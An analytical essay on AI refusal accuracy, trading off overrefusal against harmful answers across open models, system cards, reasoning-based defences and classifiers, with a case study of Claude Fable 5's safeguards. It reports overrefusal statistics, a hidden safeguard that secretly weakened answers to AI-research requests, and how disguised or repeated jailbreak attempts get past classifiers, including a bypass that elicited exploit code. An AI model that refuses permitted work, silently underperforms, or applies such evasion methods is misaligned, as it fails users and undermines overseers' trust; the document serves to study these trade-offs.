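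The balance between the two effects has a simple form if the error rates are first converted to positions on the bell curve:

cov(Φ⁻¹(M), Φ⁻¹(F)) = var(d′)/4 − var(c).

The covariance is zero when the standard deviation of d′ across models is twice that of c. It would be negative if developers differed mainly in how cautious they were, and positive if they differed mainly in how well their models recognised harm. The formula applies only roughly to the audit's correlation, which uses raw percentages, but one would expect a value near zero if the models differed substantially in both respects.

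### Larger and newer open models

Comparing models from the same family removes some of the differences between developers. The table gives Al Hasan and Biswas's results for three families. It omits the rate of harmful answers to ToxiGen's toxic prompts, which was below 0.25% for all of these models.

| Model | OR-Bench safe prompts refused | OR-Bench toxic prompts answered harmfully | ToxiGen harmless prompts refused |
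|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.38% | 0.00% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 17.08% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67% | 0.46% | 8.61% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.26% | 4.36% | 1.99% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 0.85% | 4.30% | 3.24% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 2.91% | 0.33% | 2.67% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 3.32% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0.00% | 2.58% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.32% | 0.00% | 3.43% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 0.93% |
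| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.13% | 15.69% | 0.64% |

Larger size improved accuracy most clearly in the DeepSeek family. On OR-Bench, the 32B model refused safe prompts and answered toxic ones harmfully about half as often as the 7B model. It still gave harmful answers to nearly one in six toxic prompts, a hundred times the rate of the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the 32B model refused fewer safe prompts than the 7B model on both test sets, but the 72B model refused slightly more than the 32B. Neither of the two larger models gave any harmful answers on OR-Bench.

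Llama-3.3-70B differs from Llama-3.1-8B mostly in having a looser threshold for refusal. On OR-Bench, it refused one-fourteenth as many safe prompts but gave harmful answers to about nine times as many toxic ones. The separation between safe and toxic prompts was nearly the same, at about 4.4 for the small model and 4.5 for the large one. On ToxiGen, the large model made fewer errors of both kinds. Because it is newer as well as larger, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

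Qwen's three 7B models are a cleaner test of whether newer models refuse more accurately. Qwen-2 gave far fewer harmful answers than Qwen-1.5 but refused more safe prompts. Qwen-2.5 kept harmful answers low and returned overrefusal on OR-Bench to Qwen-1.5's rate. From Qwen-1.5 to Qwen-2.5, harmful answers fell from about 28 in 655 to 1 in 655, while overrefusal on ToxiGen hardly changed. Llama's small models did not improve as steadily. Llama 3 refused far more of ToxiGen's harmless prompts than Llama 2, and Llama 3.1 then reversed most of the increase.

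Al Hasan and Biswas report that model families keep their tendencies across sizes and generations, with Llama cautious and Qwen permissive but accurate. They infer that post-training shapes refusals more than architecture or size does. This fits the results for Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which are similar in size but behave very differently. However, the differences between families were not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for overrefusal and 0.14 for underrefusal), and the test covered only a few generations of two families.

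The largest Llama model is also an exception to the pattern. It refused fewer of ToxiGen's harmless prompts than any Qwen model in the audit, even though the 8B Llama models were much more cautious.

### Uneven errors across groups of people

A model's average error rate can hide large differences between subjects. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of ToxiGen's harmless prompts overall, but 16.32% of those about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latinos. When a user wrote only that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B refused to respond, citing the risk of discrimination.

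Some groups appear more often in toxic prompts than others, which could inflate the refusal rates for prompts about them. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by recalculating each group's rate as though every group had the same mix of toxic and harmless prompts:

adjusted refusal rate = Σ P(refusal | group, t) × P(t),

where t is either toxic or harmless and P(t) is that type's share of the whole test set. In their table of results for ToxiGen, the correction changes no group's rate by more than about 1.2 percentage points. It could not explain Llama's 16.32% in any case, because that figure comes from harmless prompts alone.

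The audit shows that models protect some groups less well than others, but the least protected group depends on the model. Its headline result on underrefusal, that models protect people with disabilities less well than racial and religious groups, is based mainly on Airavata. That model gave harmful answers to 8.99% of toxic prompts about mental disability, compared with 4.22% of toxic prompts overall. No other model's rate was clearly highest for mental disability. DeepSeek-R1-7B had its lowest rate of the 13 groups for mental disability (0.05%) and its highest for prompts about Jewish people (0.59%).

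### What the system cards report

Frontier developers publish their own error rates in system cards, the reports released with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers both overrefusal and underrefusal. Anthropic tested the models in-house on two sets of single requests, one harmful and one sensitive but harmless, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It tested each model alone and, where possible, with the Claude.ai system prompt. The safety classifiers were off, so the results describe refusals the models learned in training.

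| Model | Harmful requests helped, no system prompt | Harmful requests helped, Claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, no system prompt | Harmless requests refused, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.54% | 1.21% | 0.35% | 0.55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.35% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 1.49% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
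| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.91% | not offered | 0.03% | not offered |

Opus 5 is more capable than Opus 4.8. Without a system prompt, it wrongly refused only about a quarter as many harmless requests, but it also helped with more harmful ones. On Claude.ai, the two models have almost the same separation, about 4.8, so the small difference between them looks like a slightly looser threshold. Without the system prompt, the separation rises from about 4.7 for Opus 4.8 to 4.9 for Opus 5, but with error rates this close to zero, the calculation depends heavily on whether the bell curve is the right shape.

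When tested without a system prompt, Fable 5 overrefused and underrefused less often than Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less capable. That is some evidence that capability helps. However, no other model in the table matched Opus 4.8 on harmful requests in that test. On Claude.ai, only Sonnet 5 matched it, and Sonnet 5 refused nearly three times as many harmless requests as Opus 4.8.

Anthropic traces the extra harmful answers from Opus 5 mainly to conversations about illegal drugs and disordered eating. The model sometimes gave more practical detail than the situation justified, such as numerical targets for a particular user. It also tended to explain its refusals at greater length, and one explanation could have helped someone keep fake social media accounts from being detected. In these cases the harm came from how much detail the model gave about a sensitive subject, so deciding more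 accurately whether to refuse would not necessarily prevent it.

The system prompt reduced harmful answers and increased wrong refusals in all four models that Anthropic tested with and without it. A moving threshold produces this pattern, as in Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiments. However, the conditions also differed in their use of reasoning. Opus 5 always reasons before answering on Claude.ai, while its score without a system prompt combines tests with reasoning on and off.

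A model that rarely refuses harmless requests in these tests may still refuse many legitimate requests from specialists. Opus 4.8 refused 0.35% of harmless requests in Anthropic's test but 57% of the benign protein-design prompts on the RefusalBench leaderboard. RefusalBench covers a narrower and more sensitive subject, and its figures include blocks by Anthropic's classifiers. J fell sharply for Opus 4.7 on the same benchmark, which shows that a newer system can also be worse for its users.

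OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that GPT-6 Astra was a "Pareto improvement" on GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own tests, meaning it did better on both overrefusal and underrefusal. As in Anthropic's tests, the model ran without system-level safeguards. OpenAI says Astra is also less likely to add unnecessary or judgmental warnings to its answers.

The prompts resembled difficult conversations from real use, and OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models had not yet handled well. This selection can favour a new model. Suppose two equally good models each fail independently on 5% of conversations. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second 95%. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in its jailbreak test, where GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower partly because the attacks had been designed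 to defeat earlier models. Astra's advantage is probably real, since it appears in several kinds of test, but these prompts don't measure how large it would be in ordinary use.

### When capability moves the threshold

A more capable model may need a lower threshold for blocking, because its harmful answers would be more useful to an attacker. Anthropic gives this reason for choosing a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1, which was better at hacking. It accepted that the model's classifiers would block some harmless work. The classifiers still produced fewer false positives than those of Fable 5 had at launch, which suggests that other improvements more than offset the extra caution. They remained more likely to trigger than the classifiers on the less capable Opus 5.

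The definition of an error can also change between models. Anthropic reports that the classifiers on Opus 5 block much less defensive coding than those on Fable 5 while catching nearly as many harmful requests. One reason is a new rule that lets Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, where the search is more often a step towards an attack. Allowing a category of requests lowers the number of refusals even if the classifier is no better at telling a defender from an attacker.

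Training a model to refuse more cautiously can reduce underrefusal but increase overrefusal. In cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

Models can refuse differently for reasons other than capability. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong additional safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. If a biologist gets an answer from Mythos 5.2 and a refusal from Fable 5.2, the added safeguards are the likely reason.

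### More time to reason

In principle, a reasoning model can use its chain of thought (the intermediate steps it writes before an answer) to work out what a request is for. OpenAI says reasoning helps its models follow specific safety policies. But a model can also use its reasoning to plan how to carry out the request.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) found that three small DeepSeek-R1 models resisted a set of jailbreaks much better with their chain of thought switched off. The comparison measured only underrefusal, so it doesn't show whether switching off reasoning helped the models recognise harm better or simply made them refuse more.

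The researchers concluded that a model should decide whether a request is safe before it starts to reason. Their training method, PreSafe, does this in three steps:

1. They give queries to a safer model, which can be the same model with reasoning switched off, and record which ones it refuses. They train a small text classifier to predict these refusals.
2. The classifier assigns a refusal probability to a larger set of queries. This is much faster than running a reasoning model on each one.
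3. They attach a simple scoring layer to the reasoning model. It reads the model's internal activity on the query, before any reasoning, and training pushes its score towards the classifier's probability. The training changes the model's own weights, so that its early activity carries more information about safety.

During the third step the model also learns from examples to refuse harmful queries immediately and to reason as usual about harmless ones. The full training objective is

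L = L_task + λ × L_align,

where L_task is the error on those examples, L_align is the gap between the scoring layer and the classifier, and λ sets how much the second part counts. The classifier and the scoring layer are needed only for training.

Chen and colleagues tested six models on 500 ordinary queries from Alpaca and 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT. They compared PreSafe with R2D, an earlier method that trains models to reason about safety.

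| Model | Harmless refused: original | Harmless refused: R2D | Harmless refused: PreSafe | Harmful refused: original | Harmful refused: R2D | Harmful refused: PreSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 4.0% | 38.2% | 11.4% | 34.0% | 83.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 4.4% | 44.8% | 7.0% | 47.1% | 91.9% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8% | 37.2% | 8.8% | 49.4% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.8% | 50.0% | 10.4% | 74.0% | 90.6% | 97.1% |
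| Qwen3 8B | 11.8% | 71.8% | 10.8% | 73.6% | 98.5% | 95.5% |
| Skywork 7B | 9.0% | 37.6% | 13.8% | 33.0% | 84.0% | 93.0% |

R2D mostly made the models stricter. On the bell-curve model, the separation for DeepSeek-R1 7B was 1.3 both before and after R2D, and it fell slightly in three of the other five models. PreSafe raised the separation in all six models, from between 0.9 and 1.8 to between 2.6 and 3.2. With PreSafe, overrefusal and underrefusal both fell in the two Qwen3 models. The other four models refused more harmless queries, but the increases were small compared with the improvement on harmful requests. In the two DeepSeek models that Chen and colleagues checked, PreSafe left performance on maths and science problems about the same.

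These results provide little evidence about difficult cases, because the harmless queries were ordinary ones rather than ones that look harmful. Even so, the PreSafe models refused 7% to 14% of them, far too many for any commercial chatbot. A harder set of jailbreaks still succeeded 14% to 25% of the time.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from deciding early. Training DeepSeek-R1 7B on the same examples without the scoring layer reduced the attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 66% to 11.2%, and adding the layer reduced it to 5.4%. The layer made a much larger difference on the harder jailbreaks, where attacks succeeded 53.6% of the time without it and 18.8% with it. The researchers did not report wrong refusals for the version without the layer, so part of the layer's effect could come from a lower threshold for refusing.

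The effect of reasoning seems to depend on what developers train a model to use it for. The DeepSeek-R1 models, which are strong at maths for their size, had the highest rates of harmful answers on OR-Bench in the 21-model audit. SAVeR², by contrast, rewards a model for using its reasoning to check whether a suspicious request is safe.

### When identical words have different purposes

More capable models cannot avoid every error. Suppose 999 researchers and one attacker send the same question, and the system receives only the text. Refusing them all denies 999 researchers a legitimate answer, while answering them all helps the attacker. Refusing at random half the time would still deny about 500 researchers and leave an even chance of helping the attacker. For this group, the ROC curve is the diagonal of random guessing, however capable the model is.

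For a given wording x, let p(x) be the share of its senders who intend harm. The lowest expected cost that any system can achieve on that wording is

min[p(x) × C_miss, (1 − p(x)) × C_false].

A more capable model can estimate p(x) more accurately, which helps it choose the less harmful of the two mistakes. It cannot move p(x) itself closer to 0 or 1, because p(x) depends on the people who send x.

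The best policy may wrongly refuse more people when a model is more capable, because the model's answers can do more harm. If 1,000 people ask the same question and one of them would misuse the answer, the best policy is to answer everyone when answering that person is 500 times as bad as wrongly refusing someone else. If a stronger model's answer would make it 5,000 times as bad, the best policy is to refuse everyone, even if that model understands the question perfectly.

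Only more information can separate the researchers from the attacker. Suppose the system can ask for proof of a research job, which 90% of the researchers can supply and the attacker can fake 1% of the time. If it answers only those who supply proof, it wrongly refuses about 100 researchers instead of 999, and the attacker gets an answer only 1% of the time. Both error rates are low, even though the model understands the question no better than before.

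OpenAI already uses information of this kind with GPT-6 Astra. A safeguard called safety context combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations, which can reveal an intention that no single message shows. OpenAI has also trained Astra so that its refusal boundary can be stricter for users flagged as potentially high risk. If such a flag were 20 times as common among attackers as among researchers, the probability that a flagged user asking the same question intends harm would be about 2%, up from 0.1% without the flag. A system with a threshold of 0.5% should then refuse flagged users and answer the others, though about 98% of the people it refused would still be researchers.

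## What disguised requests do to the error rates

A classifier's error rates on ordinary traffic are a poor guide to how it handles an attacker who rewrites a harmful request until it passes, because the attacker is looking for mistakes that ordinary users run into only by accident.

Suppose there are 10,000 ways to word a harmful request and a classifier blocks all but ten. If people chose their wording at random, the miss rate would be 0.1%. But an attacker who finds one of those ten wordings can use it every time, so for that attacker the miss rate is 100%. Against attackers, how hard the missed wordings are to find therefore matters more than how many there are.

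In the bell-curve model, a disguise lowers the risk scores of harmful requests and doesn't change the scores of harmless ones. The classifier with a separation of 3 catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 8.8% of harmless ones. If a disguise lowers the harmful scores by one standard deviation, the catch rate falls to 74%. To catch 95% again, the developer would have to lower the threshold until the classifier refused 36% of harmless requests.

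Public test sets can hide this weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

The two sets had different mixes of prompts, with about 500 harmless prompts in the public set and 135 harmful ones in the new set. But even if Qwen3Guard labelled every harmless public prompt correctly, it must have caught about 85% of the harmful public ones, compared with at most 36% of the harmful new ones. Young suspects that the models' training data included public test prompts. The new prompts may also have been harder, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B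 lost only 6.5 percentage points, so a large drop is not inevitable. However, the model was also one of two that sometimes wrote harmful content instead of classifying the prompt.

### Repeated attempts

Young sent each prompt once, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a chance m of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

With a miss rate of 1%, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of success within 10 attempts, 63% within 100 and over 99% within 500. Cutting the miss rate to 0.1% raises the number of attempts needed for an even chance of success from 69 to about 690.

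The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, so a failure reveals nothing about the next attempt. Real attempts often violate these assumptions. A classifier with no randomness gives identical requests identical scores, so resending the same words doesn't help. An attacker who learns from each block does better than the formula predicts. Attempts also succeed much more often for some harmful requests than for others.

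The last of these can greatly change the result. The table compares two systems that each answer 1% of harmful requests on the first attempt. In one, every request has a 1% chance of being answered at each attempt. In the other, a tenth of the requests have a 10% chance and the rest have none.

| Attempts per request | Requests answered at least once, equal odds | Requests answered at least once, unequal odds |
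|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 10.0% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 10.0% |

A test with one attempt per request could not tell these systems apart. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, therefore estimate how the odds vary between requests. They assume that the odds follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. For a large number of attempts N, the share of harmful requests answered at least once is then about

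1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The smaller α is, the more slowly extra attempts pay off. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, which the researchers used in a simulation, an attacker gets answers to 9% of requests on the first attempt, about 73% within 100 attempts and 89% within 1,000. If every request had the same 9% odds, 100 attempts would be enough for nearly all of them.

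From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted success rates after 1,000 attempts with an average error below 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. Feng and colleagues also found that rankings can reverse as attempts increase. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one kind of attack was less successful than another on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth. A developer who compared defences by their single-attempt miss rates could choose the wrong one.

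Repeated attempts also make an attacker easier to detect. At a miss rate of 1%, an attacker is blocked about 99 times for every success. If the developer suspended accounts after ten blocks, an attacker with one account would have less than a 10% chance of succeeding first. But an attacker could open more accounts, and the limit would also suspend legitimate specialists. Google DeepMind's probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks. At that rate, a security researcher would reach ten blocks after about 150 such questions. OpenAI restricts or bans accounts that its monitors flag, but calls this practice a coarse tool for dual-use subjects and accepts that it may affect valuable defensive work.

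Missing one harmful request matters less when causing the harm takes many steps. OpenAI expects that someone trying to cause severe biological harm would need repeated, tailored help, so it worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of defence.

### The safety margin

Anthropic allows for disguise with a wide safety margin, so a request has to look very clearly safe to pass. In a July 2026 post about Claude Fable 5, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

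| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised test attacks on a client's systems, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
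| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some false positives |

The safety margin covers much of the low-risk category and some of the benign one. Anthropic would prefer to allow many of these requests, but blocks them so that fewer high-risk ones get through.

Setting the refusal threshold below the level of serious harm limits what an attacker can obtain with a disguised request. Suppose risk is scored from 0 to 100 and serious harm begins at 70. If the threshold is also 70, a disguise that lowers a request's score by 20 points can obtain content with a true risk of up to 90. If the threshold is 40, the same disguise can only obtain content with a true risk of up to 60, which is below the level of serious harm. To obtain seriously harmful content, a disguise would have to lower the score by more than the 30-point margin. But the lower threshold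 also makes the system refuse every undisguised request between 40 and 70.

Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch so it could make the model's other capabilities widely available.

A margin for disguised requests adds fewer wrong refusals when the classifier is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In the bell-curve example, a margin of one standard deviation raised wrong refusals from 8.8% to 36%. For a classifier with a separation of 4, the same margin raises them from 0.93% to 8.8%. Even with the margin, the second classifier refuses no more harmless requests than the first did without one.

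A margin gives little protection against a disguise that works no matter how dangerous the request is. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. Minor ones unblock only requests in the margin or some ambiguous requests, narrow harmful ones unblock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones unblock a wide range of harmful behaviours. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic judged that every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 had been minor and said nobody had yet found a universal one.

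How serious a miss is also depends on what other tools the attacker could use. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks has five levels, from 0 to 4, and is based on four factors: how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 overall, whatever its other scores.

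The post illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have been serious. The same answer today would score 0, because every scanner detects the flaw. C_miss in the cost rule for thresholds can therefore fall over time even if the model's answer stays the same.

### The June 2026 retraining

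Amazon researchers found a bypass, which Anthropic considered minor, that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of the researchers' report, it placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, three days after the models' release. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

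Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work that Fable 5's classifiers blocked as a precaution.

It retrained the classifier anyway. The new version blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

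This is direct evidence that closing a gap can increase overrefusal, although Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase. Programmers who want to fix a flaw and attackers who want to exploit it both have to find it first, so a classifier that learns to block the search for flaws will tend to block some debugging.

The benefit is harder to judge. If weaker models give the same help, blocking it in Fable 5 prevents little harm. But the bypass had led to a suspension of more than two weeks, which made a miss far more harmful to Anthropic than the content would suggest. A developer in that position has reason to choose a stricter threshold than the risk from attackers alone would justify.

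The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique. Even at a 1% miss rate, a user who made 69 independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one past the classifier. Anthropic says the answers that still get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

### Visible and hidden safeguards

A notice that a request was blocked also shows an attacker which wording failed. Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology safeguards pass blocked requests to a weaker model and notify the user. At launch, Fable 5 also had a hidden safeguard for requests about developing frontier language models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Fable 5 would answer these requests less effectively without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

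In a later statement, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which Anthropic said allowed it to release the model quickly with "very few false positives".

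An attacker who sees every block can adjust the request and try again, so a visible safeguard needs a wider safety margin. If the safeguard is hidden, the attacker has to work out whether each answer is the model's best, and so learns less from each attempt.

The critics' main objection was about trust. Understanding AI quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, as calling a model that secretly becomes less intelligent "categorically misaligned". If any answer about AI development might be deliberately weak, users cannot tell a safeguard from an ordinary mistake. This doubt affects everyone in the field, including the great majority whose requests the system never flags. Critics also worried that academic researchers' tests of the model might measure the safeguard instead.

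Others questioned Anthropic's motives. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology, told his followers that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering others, as Goldman reports. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* also mentions the suspicion that the company wanted to avoid helping competitors.

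Using hidden safeguards to reduce overrefusal can also make each false positive more harmful than an ordinary refusal, because a user who does not know that an answer was weakened may rely on it instead of going elsewhere. Outsiders cannot count these false positives either. The 0.03% flag rate is Anthropic's own estimate, and wrongly flagged users would not have known to complain.

Anthropic reversed the policy within about two days of the launch and apologised for what it called "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and developers using Anthropic's API receive a reason for the refusal. The company decided that users should know which safeguards apply to them, but it did not withdraw its claim that hidden safeguards can be narrower. It warned Goldman that users might see more false positives because of its work on the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change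 but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

### Overrefusal from added defences

Anthropic's posts give few figures on how badly its defences affect harmless users. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 11 published defences on six small open models, using XSTest and 1,000 safe queries from real users. The table gives averages across the six models for six of the defences.

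| Defence | How it works | Unsafe XSTest prompts accepted | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Real user queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 18.5% | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| Self-Defend | The model checks the request before answering | 2.3% | 43.3% | 26.7% |
| Self-Exam | The model checks its own answer | 16.8% | 12.8% | 4.3% |
| SmoothLLM | The model answers several altered copies of the prompt | 16.9% | 8.9% | 3.4% |
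| Perplexity filter | A rule rejects text that a language model finds improbable | 17.6% | 16.5% | 43.8% |
| Retokenization | The system splits the prompt into unusual pieces | 21.0% | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| Self-Paraphrase | The model rewords the request first | 26.2% | 4.5% | 4.2% |

The refusal columns count only full refusals, because the published figures for partial refusals are inconsistent. For one model and defence, full and partial refusals add up to 111%.

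Self-Defend was by far the best of these defences at stopping unsafe prompts, but mostly by making the models stricter. With it, Mistral refused 81% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 0.4%. On the bell-curve model, the separation between safe and unsafe prompts stayed about the same in Llama and Qwen and fell in DeepSeek, Mistral and Phi. Gemma's separation cannot be calculated because it accepted no unsafe prompts with Self-Defend. Retokenization increased both kinds of error on average.

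In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the perplexity filter rejected 43% to 45% of real user queries on every model, while reducing the acceptance of unsafe prompts by only about one percentage point. These results are a strong reason not to use the filter as a default for general-purpose assistants, although Zhang and colleagues recommend it as often the safest default because it takes little compute and hardly affects scores on maths, law and health questions. The filter also rejected far fewer of XSTest's safe prompts than of the real queries, which shows that XSTest alone is not enough to measure overrefusal.

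The comparison probably understates the benefits of these defences, because developers designed them to stop disguised requests and XSTest's unsafe prompts are plain ones. A defence that does little against plain requests could still stop enough disguised ones to justify its drawbacks, but we cannot tell from this experiment whether it does.

### Better judgment and the room for disguise

A disguise changes how a request looks, but the answer still has to contain something useful to the attacker. A system that can analyse the meaning of the whole exchange can therefore recognise some harmful requests however they are worded. It should miss fewer disguised requests without needing a lower threshold for refusal, except where an attacker and a legitimate user need exactly the same answer.

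OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra allow a partial check because they include both disguised requests and harmless ones. SecureBio, a nonprofit research organisation, tested the two models' biology safeguards with a test called BioTIER.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity jailbreaks refused | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Severe biology jailbreaks refused | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Severe biology requests handled safely | 94.3% | 99.8% |
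| Benign biology requests overrefused | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| BioTIER: requests that should be refused, refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| BioTIER: benign requests refused | 1.0% | 4.7% |

The jailbreak results exaggerate the improvement, because the attacking models had targeted Astra's predecessors. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise one attacker's style. Even so, an attacker who chose cybersecurity prompts at random from a large set like this one would have about an even chance of succeeding within eight attempts if the model were the only defence. In use, the attacker would also have to get past OpenAI's separate classifiers.

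OpenAI warns that the higher jailbreak scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family, may partly reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests. The company reports that Astra overrefuses less than its predecessors in general but more in biology. OpenAI also expected Astra's cybersecurity safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it eventually intends.

OpenAI's own biology test suggests that Astra is both stricter and better at distinguishing benign requests from severe ones. On the bell-curve model, the separation between the two rises from about 3.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.9 for Astra, though this estimate is rough because a safe answer is not always a refusal. On BioTIER, however, the separation is about 2.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.6 for Astra, so a lower threshold could explain the whole change there.

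The two tests used different requests and different systems. OpenAI tested the model alone, while SecureBio tested it with safeguards, which is closer to what the public uses. One possible explanation is that the model's judgment improved but the safeguards became stricter. Biologists with harmless questions would then see more refusals even though the model's judgment had improved.

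## What overrefusal costs, with Claude Fable 5 as the main case

A false positive rate counts every wrong refusal equally, but one refusal can waste a minute of a user's time and another can waste a day's work. The threshold rule depends on this loss, C_false, and a developer who underestimates it will set the threshold too strictly.

The most direct harm from overrefusal is that the user doesn't get help. Someone who wanted a definition can look it up elsewhere, but a nurse with an unusual lab result or an engineer closing a security hole may have no equally good source. Users can reword the request and try again, but that takes time and can make them look suspicious, because attackers also reword blocked requests.

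After repeated refusals, people may also stop asking about a subject, doubt the answers they do get, or move to a tool with weaker safeguards. Refusing to help defenders who find and fix software flaws can make other people less safe too.

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports one sign of users leaving. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards kept intervening. Perla was describing only his own customers, and his company probably gains when they use several models. A stronger test would randomly assign users to a strict or a loose classifier, then compare how much work they finish and how many leave.

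The evidence on Claude Fable 5 consists of complaints, benchmark scores and Anthropic's own counts. Anthropic also offers the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos, so comparing the two can help estimate some of the usefulness lost to the safeguards.

### Fallback in the app and through the API

Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, although the classifiers diverted most requests about biology and chemistry.

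*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that users' experience depended on how they reached the model. Anthropic's own apps switched to Opus 4.8 automatically. Developers who used the API, the interface through which other software calls the model, got a refusal unless they had turned on an option to retry the request with Opus 4.8.

Anthropic said it would inform users of every fallback. But Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so a program that read only the answers could mistake Opus 4.8's work for Fable 5's.

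Anthropic argues that a fallback is far better for the user than an outright refusal. A user wrongly diverted to the fallback model loses the difference in quality between the two models' answers, which is small for an easy question and larger for difficult work. In blinded comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. If their judgment is reliable, a biologist diverted to Opus 4.8 would usually get a less promising hypothesis.

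Fallback also affects where the threshold should be. Suppose a miss is 999 times as bad as an outright refusal of a harmless request, which puts the threshold at 0.1%. If a weaker answer does a fifth as much harm to the user as a refusal, the threshold drops to about 0.02%. The developer should then divert many requests that it would not have refused outright. Each wrongly diverted request does less harm than a refusal would, but there are more of them, so a fallback rate is not directly comparable with a refusal rate.

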